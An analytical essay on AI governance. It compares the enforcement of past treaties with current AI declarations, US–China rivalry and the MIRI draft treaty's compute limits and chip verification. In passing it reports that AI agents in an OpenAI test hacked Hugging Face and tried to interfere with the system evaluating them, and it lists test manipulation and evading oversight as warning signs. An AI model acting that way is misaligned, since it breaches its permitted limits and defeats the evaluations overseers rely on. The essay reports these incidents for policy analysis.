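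Oil tankers provide a real example. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could check a ship's papers and detain it, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was also much easier to check, so the penalty does not explain all of the improvement.

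Downs and colleagues call the Montreal Protocol shallow. They note that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it, and they cite economists who thought polluters were ready to make the cuts voluntarily. But companies that expect a ban may cut early because of it, and governments soon strengthened the treaty from halving CFC use to ending it. As the required cuts grew, governments added funding and a procedure for handling breaches, roughly as Downs and colleagues would predict.

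The missile treaties of the late Cold War demanded deep cuts without formal penalties, which is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. They suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system was the reason, but the Soviet Union agreed to scrap its intermediate-range missiles in 1987, four years before it dissolved.

Neither side fully accounts for the CFC-11 episode. The foam makers knew what they were doing and profited from it, so clearer rules would not have stopped them. But there is little sign that the Chinese government wanted the emissions, and no other state imposed sanctions on China. Foreign scientists exposed the problem, and China punished its own companies. This kind of enforcement works only when a government has little to gain from the breach.

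### What 224 studies found

Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to settle the question statistically in a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their plan, published in advance as *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included comparing treaties by enforcement mechanism. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

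Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, found that treaties on trade and finance had consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. In these five fields, the only design choice linked to better results was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because members benefit directly from keeping their markets open and can easily close them to a member that closes its own.

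The result supports Downs and colleagues, but less strongly than it first appears. States choose which treaties to equip with penalties, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, so those treaties would have worked anyway. The reviewers also had to put child labour, pollution and war on a common statistical scale, which is a better measure of how clearly a study detected an effect than of how much the effect mattered. A category with no significant average effect can still contain a success like the ozone treaty. The review also left out agreements between two countries, which excluded most Soviet–American arms control, the nearest precedent for a deal between the United States and China. Poirier and Hoffman call for better and broader evidence.

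They also found that treaties negotiated in smaller groups seemed to have larger effects. This is encouraging for advanced AI, because a first agreement would need only a few countries.

### Trade penalties for an AI treaty

Trade penalties could hurt more for AI than they did for CFCs. Many chemical companies can make CFCs, but only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Members of an AI treaty could ban sales of these machines and chips to states that refuse its limits, as Article 4 restricted equipment for making CFCs. Customs officers can also stop shipments of chips and machines, and, as with the tankers, a rule about equipment is easier to enforce than a rule about conduct.

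Banning products designed with a forbidden AI model, such as software or drugs, would be harder, because they need not carry any trace of the model. The ozone negotiators faced the same problem when they considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They concluded in 1993 that such a ban was not feasible.

The greatest difference is what a country gives up. A country that stopped using CFCs still had refrigerators, at a modest extra cost, and some chemical companies expected to profit from the substitutes. The most advanced AI has no comparable substitute. In the earlier calculation, if staying outside is worth 60 instead of 6, a country does better outside even when all its trading partners have joined. The loss of trade would have to be more than six times as large to make joining the better choice.

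Aid has a similar problem. The Multilateral Fund could work out the cost of refitting a factory, but nobody can estimate the value of the military and economic advantages that a government might expect from superintelligence. Members could instead offer chips for permitted uses and access to approved AI models. This would probably attract countries that had little chance of building the most advanced systems themselves, but it would appeal less to the United States and China.

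The penalties would also fall unevenly. The United States and its allies control most of the chip supply chain, and the United States already restricts chip exports to China, so China could see a treaty ban as a continuation of that policy. To put similar pressure on the United States, China would have to restrict exports of other goods, such as the rare earth metals it refines.

The exemption for outsiders who comply might help if a president could not win the two-thirds of the Senate needed to approve the treaty. The president could still limit AI companies under domestic law, if Congress had granted the power, and submit the same data that members submit. Members could then treat the United States as complying and keep trading with it, though a later president could lift the limits without breaking a treaty.

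## The AI agreements signed so far and the obstacles to a binding one

Governments have signed one treaty on AI and a series of political commitments. None of them gives inspectors a right of entry, limits AI systems' capabilities, or includes anything like the ozone treaty's trade bans. The few that both the United States and China have accepted commit them to little.

### The Council of Europe convention

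The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. Parties must make sure that public authorities' AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, tell people when they are dealing with a machine and give people harmed by an AI system a way to complain. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend some uses, but each government decides for itself.

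Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to companies or address the risks they pose through "other appropriate measures". American negotiators had wanted this flexibility. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway and the European Union chose to apply the obligations directly, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

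The exemptions matter more for advanced AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security. A model still in research and testing is also generally exempt, unless the tests could interfere with people's rights. Yet the best-known AI accident of 2026 happened during a test. In July, agents in an OpenAI test run hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

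Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Parties settle disputes by negotiation, and any party may leave on about three months' notice.

The treaty is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, in May. To take effect, the treaty needs ratification by five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council. No EU country has signed separately, so the three members will probably have to come from outside the EU, for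 example Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine. Even if four more signatories ratified it this month, the three-month waiting period would delay entry into force until April 2027.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Since 2023 governments have also held a series of AI summits, each of which ended with a declaration.

| Summit | Main content | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and countries should study the risks together | Signed | Signed |
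| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Governments should agree on thresholds for severe risk | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More countries should share in AI's benefits, through voluntary cooperation | Signed | Signed |

The Seoul meeting came closest to setting a limit on AI development. Sixteen companies promised there to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Ministers hoped to agree on shared thresholds by the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. Britain declined to sign the statement, complaining that it offered too little on global governance and national security.

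The New Delhi declaration drew the widest support, from nearly 90 countries and international organisations. Downs and colleagues would expect such wide support for a declaration that requires almost nothing.

### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence without recommending particular policies, and its mandate excludes military AI. The dialogue lets all governments discuss AI without negotiating anything. Even so, the United States was one of two countries to vote against the panel's members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026.

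The panel published a brief on AI agents and the loss of human control on 21 September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face attack, which was quicker than its mandate might suggest. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) summarises the brief as a warning of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Shared evidence could be useful if governments ever have to decide whether someone has broken an agreement. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, American allies had no evidence they trusted more than Washington's.

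But the panel can study only what companies and governments disclose. It has no power to demand a model, a log or a visit.

### The declarations of autumn 2026

Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal on the day the panel's brief came out. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. The institution is the boldest idea in any of these texts, but the leaders committed only to calling for it. The United States, China, France and Britain did not join the appeal.

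French president Emmanuel Macron then hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments, researchers and companies promised to work on a common way of evaluating the most capable models, publish the non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. AI developers also promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use. This goes further than the Council of Europe convention, which mostly does not cover unreleased models.

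The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published in full by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), qualifies its commitments. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They promise strict compliance only with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so a company in a country without such standards has promised very little. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked effective enforcement.

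Published versions of the Paris call differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. A day later, the Dutch government listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI of Japan. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not. Treaty negotiators settle on an authentic text to prevent later disputes over such wording. Because the call is a political commitment, the discrepancy has no legal effect.

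OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Neither China nor the United States signed, although Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussion. The American developers that signed therefore have at least a moral commitment to something their government has not endorsed.

### Lima and Shenzhen

The United States and China have gone furthest on military AI, which most of the other instruments don't cover. In Lima in November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It is short and leaves either side free to use AI to detect missiles or recommend a response. An officer with five minutes to act on a computer's advice might have no real control over the decision.

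By Bessent's account, President Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In television remarks the next day, quoted by AsiaOne, he said both that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Using a drone that chose its own targets in an attack a general had ordered would break the first version of the agreement but comply with the second.

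Neither government included the agreement in a written statement after the talks. In its account, China said only that the two countries should always keep AI under human control, a phrase that could mean almost anything. If American officials later complained about an autonomous Chinese weapon, they would have no text to cite. The understanding may still have some value if each leader repeated it to his generals, and a written version could come out of the military talks the two countries promised in September. According to Xinhua, Guterres has gone much further, calling for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

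| Instrument | Main commitment | Who made it | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | National bodies and a conference of the parties | Negotiation, and the remedies of treaty law once in force |
| Summit declarations | Study AI's risks and share its benefits | Varies; nearly 90 at New Delhi | Nobody | Criticism |
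| UN panel and dialogue | None; evidence and discussion | Open to all UN members | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Call for Control | Work towards testing, incident reports and perhaps an institution | 22 leaders at launch | Nobody | Criticism |
| Paris Call | Evaluate models, report incidents, be able to shut models down | Nine governments and nine companies by 10 November | National authorities and, "where appropriate", outside evaluators | Criticism, or national law where it exists |
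| Lima statement | Keep humans in control of nuclear use | United States and China | Nobody | Criticism |
| Shenzhen understanding | Keep humans involved in military decisions | United States and China, according to Bessent | Nobody | Criticism, without a text to cite |

The US–China incident channel would add communication to this list, but no duty to limit anything.

### The fear of handing over the lead

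Governments that see AI as a race worry that whoever slows down will lose it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that both countries have this fear. If American companies slow down and China does not, Washington may give up a decisive advantage, and Beijing worries about losing out in the same way to secret American work. Slowing down is rational for either side only if it is confident enough that the other is slowing down too.

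How confident depends on what the lead is worth. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10 and an unrestricted race at 2. If it restrains itself while its rival races, it gets 0. If it races alone, it wins, but it may lose control of what it builds, so it values that outcome at only 6. Let q be the probability that the rival will hold back. Restraint is the better choice when

10q > 6q + 2(1 − q)

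which is true when q is above one-third. A government in this position needs some reassurance, and verification could supply it. Now suppose that it trusts its engineers to keep control and values winning at 12. Racing is then better by 2 whatever the rival does, and verification alone cannot help. Only an expected penalty of more than 2 would make the government hold back.

Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the leading powers are in something like the harder case and describes the race as a contest for a strategic advantage that no rival could match. But each new accident gives governments a reason to value winning less. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts respond to the fear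 of China by proposing a deal like those on nuclear arms, in which both sides accept limits and verify them, so that neither country has to slow down alone.

### Washington's resistance

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Borenstein reports that he compared those who warn of disaster with people who had exaggerated climate change. A week later he had technology executives sign an agreement consisting mainly of self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes.

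Wilkinson and colleagues see a reason for this that would outlast Trump's presidency. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them under its own laws, so it has no incentive to let other countries constrain them. But American law cannot slow down a Chinese laboratory, so if the US government ever decides that foreign AI is dangerous to Americans, it will need China's cooperation.

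The administration also objects less to agreements than to institutions. Three days after Trump's speech, it announced the incident channel with China. This White House is more likely to accept a bargain between two leaders, in which each can describe the obligations as a concession by the other, than a new UN agency. Such a bargain might begin with a subject such as biological weapons, since Trump has already promised to lead an effort to use AI to enforce the ban on them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council in September that all countries could agree not to use AI to develop such weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). That agreement would be worth having, but it would hardly slow anyone down, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids the weapons themselves.

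### Beijing's suspicion

Chinese state media suspect that American calls for a slowdown are meant to preserve American dominance. The suspicion has some basis, because a freeze at today's level of technology would preserve whatever lead the United States has, and the American companies that propose one would benefit. Wagman thinks the companies' concern is genuine but agrees that it is fair to ask whether it also serves their competitive interests.

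China's objection to being inspected may be harder to overcome. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Any deal would therefore need verification methods that reveal much less, and how well they work is a technical question. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a favourable precedent. As a member, China lets international inspectors into its chemical plants, under rules that protect trade secrets and apply equally to American plants.

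China has also asked for international rules more consistently than the United States has. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, which says that AI should stay under human control, and in 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Foreign governments could test how serious China is by proposing a specific limit, set at the same level for both powers, with inspections starting on the same day in both countries. If China refused, it would have a harder time blaming American bad faith. Nobody can run this test while the United States refuses to make the offer.

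### Chips

American export controls make that suspicion worse. Bessent said in November that the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese customers could buy with a licence was the H200, the company's second tier. His department and the Commerce Department had disagreed over the restrictions, but he said the administration was now united.

Supporters of the controls see them as a substitute for a treaty. They argue that a large enough American lead would let American companies slow down for safety without falling behind, and that China would have to accept limits because it lacked chips. Opponents reply that this pressure encourages China to make its own chips. Bessent reported a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 as China tried to build up its chip industry, though he thought the industry was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its leverage and much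 of its knowledge of where China's chips are.

Washington could instead offer to relax the controls in exchange for monitoring, licensing better chips for data centres that accepted it and withdrawing the licences if China broke the agreement. China would then gain from complying, as developing countries did from the ozone fund. The two governments would have to agree while the chips are still scarce, and Washington would have to give up some of the lead that Bessent calls its best defence.

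### What the companies know

Private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out. A government that signed an AI treaty might not know whether its own companies were complying. The companies also disagree about whether to slow down. According to The Brussels Times, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

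Governments have dealt with this problem before by giving regulators the power to demand information, as they did with nuclear operators. Some companies are already asking for such rules. At the Security Council meeting, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, suggested that after an incident, companies should have to share the full record of what the agent did. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted quick and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, but Wagman notes that Beijing learns nothing from an evaluator in an American laboratory unless it has a reason to trust that evaluator.

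Chemical companies came to accept inspection, but their products did not depend on making nerve agents. An AI company whose investors expect it to build the most capable model has more to lose from a limit on capability.

### The Senate and the president

Because the US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, 34 of its 100 senators can block one. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty banning nuclear tests, three years after President Bill Clinton signed it.

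Instead of submitting a treaty to the Senate, a president can ask both houses of Congress to approve an international agreement by simple majorities, as happened in 1972 with the first Soviet–American deal to limit offensive missiles. Under international law, such an agreement binds the United States as fully as a treaty approved by the Senate. Both houses would need to be involved in an AI agreement anyway, because Congress would have to pass laws to make AI companies comply.

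The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a vote in Congress. When senators sued President Jimmy Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who has the power to end treaties. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that any American promise would outlast the next election.

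Congress has once tried to limit a president's power to withdraw from a treaty, with a 2023 law that bars leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested the law. Negotiators could also make withdrawal less damaging by requiring long notice and keeping inspectors in place until the notice period ended. They could also phase in each side's benefits, so that a side that left would forfeit the rest. Iran received sanctions relief under the 2015 nuclear deal but had no comparable leverage over the United States.

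### Countries outside the race

Most countries have no company that could build the most advanced AI, and many of their governments worry less about superintelligence than about having no share in AI at all. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give each country a basic level of computing power. The summit's closing appeal, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

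The nuclear and ozone treaties had to meet demands like these to win broad membership, though delegates from rich countries sometimes treat them as a distraction from safety. Meeting them for AI looks like an acceptable concession, because a pool of chips big enough for a region's hospitals and universities is far too small to train a leading model. The participants in Barbados also supported an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, so they did not see their demands as opposed to safety.

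A first agreement could work without these countries, since only a few states are able to break it. Their cooperation would matter later, when members needed to stop a company from moving its data centres abroad or to shut a violator out of enough markets for the penalty to be effective.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that foresight will overcome these obstacles. They think the main players' interests are too far apart for better summits to help, and that rapid progress may have to wait until a disaster makes inaction too harmful. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens vetoes. As examples, they cite Chernobyl, the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to tougher international rules for banks, and the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world.

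They recommend that governments prepare for a crisis by drafting treaties, agreeing on red lines, giving their AI safety institutes formal powers in an emergency and building private links between experts. Otherwise the rules that follow a crisis may be hasty and bad.

Governments have reached agreements quickly after past crises. They adopted the nuclear notification convention within five months of Chernobyl, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis. But both agreements deal with communication, and neither includes penalties. The exposure of Iraq's secret nuclear programme did lead to better inspections, but the resulting Additional Protocol took six years to produce, and states are free to refuse it.

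The summer of 2026 was a small test of the theory. The Hugging Face attack alarmed scientists and leaders, and within four months it had helped to bring about a UN brief, the Call for Control and the Paris Call, all of which were political commitments or advice. A worse accident might lead to more, or it might make agreement harder if the system responsible were American and the victims Chinese. China refused to take the American call after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade. The plan also assumes that people would still be able to act after the crisis, which may not hold for some of the accidents that worry Wilkinson and colleagues, because they involve the loss of control over an AI system.

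### A pact without trust

Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two powers could reach an agreement sooner if they aimed for a narrower one. They will not agree on privacy, censorship or military uses, but neither gains from an AI system that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone start an epidemic. She proposes that they negotiate when to slow development, without trying to set its general speed.

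The parties would choose warning signs in advance. Wagman's examples include a fast-growing share of AI research done by AI itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp gains in biological or hacking skills, and unusual jumps in computing power use. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, each side would slow or pause specified kinds of work. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that it is enough to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that each side is better off complying.

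This restates the cheating model, and it also leaves open who would impose the penalty. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering where Wagman once chaired a risk group, shows one way to do it. The task force has no treaty behind it, but it publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks around the world then treat business with those countries as risky. The method works well against small economies, but banks could hardly shun the United States or China, and both belong to the task force.

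A more urgent difficulty is that two of her warning signs may have appeared before anyone has agreed what to do about them. Wagman writes that Amodei had already pointed to accelerating AI research by AI, and to agents in the Hugging Face incident that tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. A pact signed now would have to either slow development at once, which is the demand she hoped to avoid, or set its thresholds above the present level and hope that they are still low enough to be safe.

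### A halt now, or no limits at all

Campaigners for a ban think it is too late for thresholds. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to immediately halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also calls for countries to require licences before development and before release, make executives criminally liable, and bar unsafe companies from their markets.

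His list is directed at individual governments, which can act without waiting for a treaty. A country without an AI industry could close its market to a reckless developer next year, and losing a large group of such markets would cost the developer a lot of money. But closing markets does not affect a model that a company or an army keeps for its own use. Halting self-improvement still depends on the few countries where it is happening, so the problem of rivalry remains.

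In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. With less than a month to go, there is no such agreement.

Others consider binding limits unwise even if governments could agree on them. Trump argues that they would sacrifice growth. Amodei favours limits, but he told the Security Council about a molecular discovery that could lead to new gene therapies, an example of what a slowdown might delay. Delangue objects to basing policy on fear and thinks the greater danger is that a few companies and countries will control powerful AI while everyone else goes without. A treaty that let only licensed developers build frontier AI could make that concentration permanent. Sceptics can also argue that rules written early may use the wrong measure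 and that treaties are slow to amend.

The ozone treaty offers an answer to the last point, since its members repeatedly tightened its limits as the science improved. The worry about concentration is more serious. An agreement could require licensed developers to share the benefits and open their safety records, but it would still leave a few organisations with abilities that the law denied to others. Whether that is worse than letting those abilities spread depends mostly on how dangerous one expects them to be, which no treaty design can settle.

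### One year

At the end of the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must be accountable too, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are.

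Guterres left the framework's legal form open, and it need not be a treaty. Judging by what followed Chernobyl and the exposure of Iraq's nuclear programme, a year would be long enough to agree on a duty to report incidents but very short for agreeing on inspections. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade Washington and Beijing to take part.

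## A draft treaty against superintelligence and how compliance would be checked

Governments have not begun to negotiate a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, but researchers have written a full draft. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Its fifteen articles would stop states and companies from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until researchers knew how to build such systems safely, which the drafters think could take decades.

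MIRI is unusually pessimistic about the risk. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence made with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Other experts are less certain, but in a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and his co-authors think a 10 per cent chance justifies a halt, because governments already demand strict precautions against far less likely disasters, such as accidents at nuclear power stations.

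### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council with two founding members, the United States and China, would run the treaty. It would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, review training runs and update the technical rules. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

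An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, spread power more widely. Its council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. The council could order a challenge inspection by majority vote. Scher and his co-authors wanted the treaty to reflect which countries lead in AI, and thought a smaller council could change the rules faster.

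That speed would put other countries at a disadvantage. The United States and China could amend the treaty without the consent of any other member. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a medium-sized model, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the plan in writing, at the site, before work could start. Countries that stayed out would fare worse, because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Like the ozone treaty's trade rules, this ban would hurt outsiders more as more suppliers joined.

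Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would hardly accept it as a party to the treaty. The drafters suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants, a three-way agreement with the United States. None of the fifteen articles covers ratification or entry into force, so negotiators would still have to settle which countries must join before anyone has to stop work.

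### The limits on training and chips

The treaty would limit the size of each training run, measured in FLOP, and the number of chips anyone could keep outside monitored sites.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit their code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques and wait for American and Chinese approval |
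| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the Technical Body makes an exception for a use such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, adds that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. Since anyone can download the weights of many older models, the drafters saw no way to recall them. Under the treaty, people could keep using these models but not retrain them extensively.

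The chip limit would require anyone with chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s to keep them at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

The two limits work together. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half an H100's rated speed for 16-bit numbers, sixteen chips perform 8 × 10¹⁵.

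10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

The drafters give times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume the chips use shorter, 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed. Either way, a group with 16 chips could soon reach the level that requires approval but would need years to reach the banned one. Larger sites would reach the banned level much faster.

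| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two weeks | Four years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 3.3 minutes | 5.6 hours | Day 1 |

An appendix to the MIRI draft sets the targets. Governments that met them would find clusters of exactly 16, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chips at about the time these could finish a banned run at the drafters' faster rate. Many clusters of other sizes could finish before governments found them. A 5,000-chip cluster would need less than five days even at the slower rate, but governments might not register it until Day 10. The largest sites would need only hours, so inspectors would have to reach them almost at once. Article V instead allows 120 days to register clusters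 of every size, and negotiators would have to choose between the two timetables.

Nobody knows how much training superintelligence would take, so the drafters chose a low threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, to leave a margin for error. A run that passed it would not necessarily be dangerous. A run a thousand times larger would occupy a site with 100,000 chips for nearly eight months, giving other governments some time to notice and respond.

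### Why the draft restricts research

A limit that counted only operations would steadily weaken as methods improved. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. A result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 unmonitored chips could perform in 54 days.

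The computation needed for the same result would fall below 10²² FLOP, the level under which developers need not report anything, after a little over four years. If methods improved tenfold a year, it would take two years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of average progress.

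Article VIII would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and designing or making better AI chips. The Technical Body would divide this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Scientists could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate.

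The line between research for a particular purpose and general progress in AI would be hard to enforce. A team working on drug discovery might find a method that halves the cost of training any model. The draft would require the team to report the method through a secure channel and keep it from spreading. The drafters cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it. But much of the early nuclear work was done in secret government laboratories, whereas AI researchers have published their methods for years and many work for private companies.

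### Finding the chips

Two reports examine how governments could check compliance with an AI treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) was co-written by the lead author of the MIRI draft. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips and rely less on searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register new ones as they leave the production line. Finding the millions of chips already in use would be harder because no central register exists. Smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone, according to the MIRI draft.

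Large sites are easy to detect because they use so much power. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can spot the power lines and waste heat of a site with more than 10,000 chips, but the drafters expect them to help little below 1,000. For smaller clusters, governments would have to combine sales records, compulsory declarations and tips. Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras, much as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They could start now if governments let them in.

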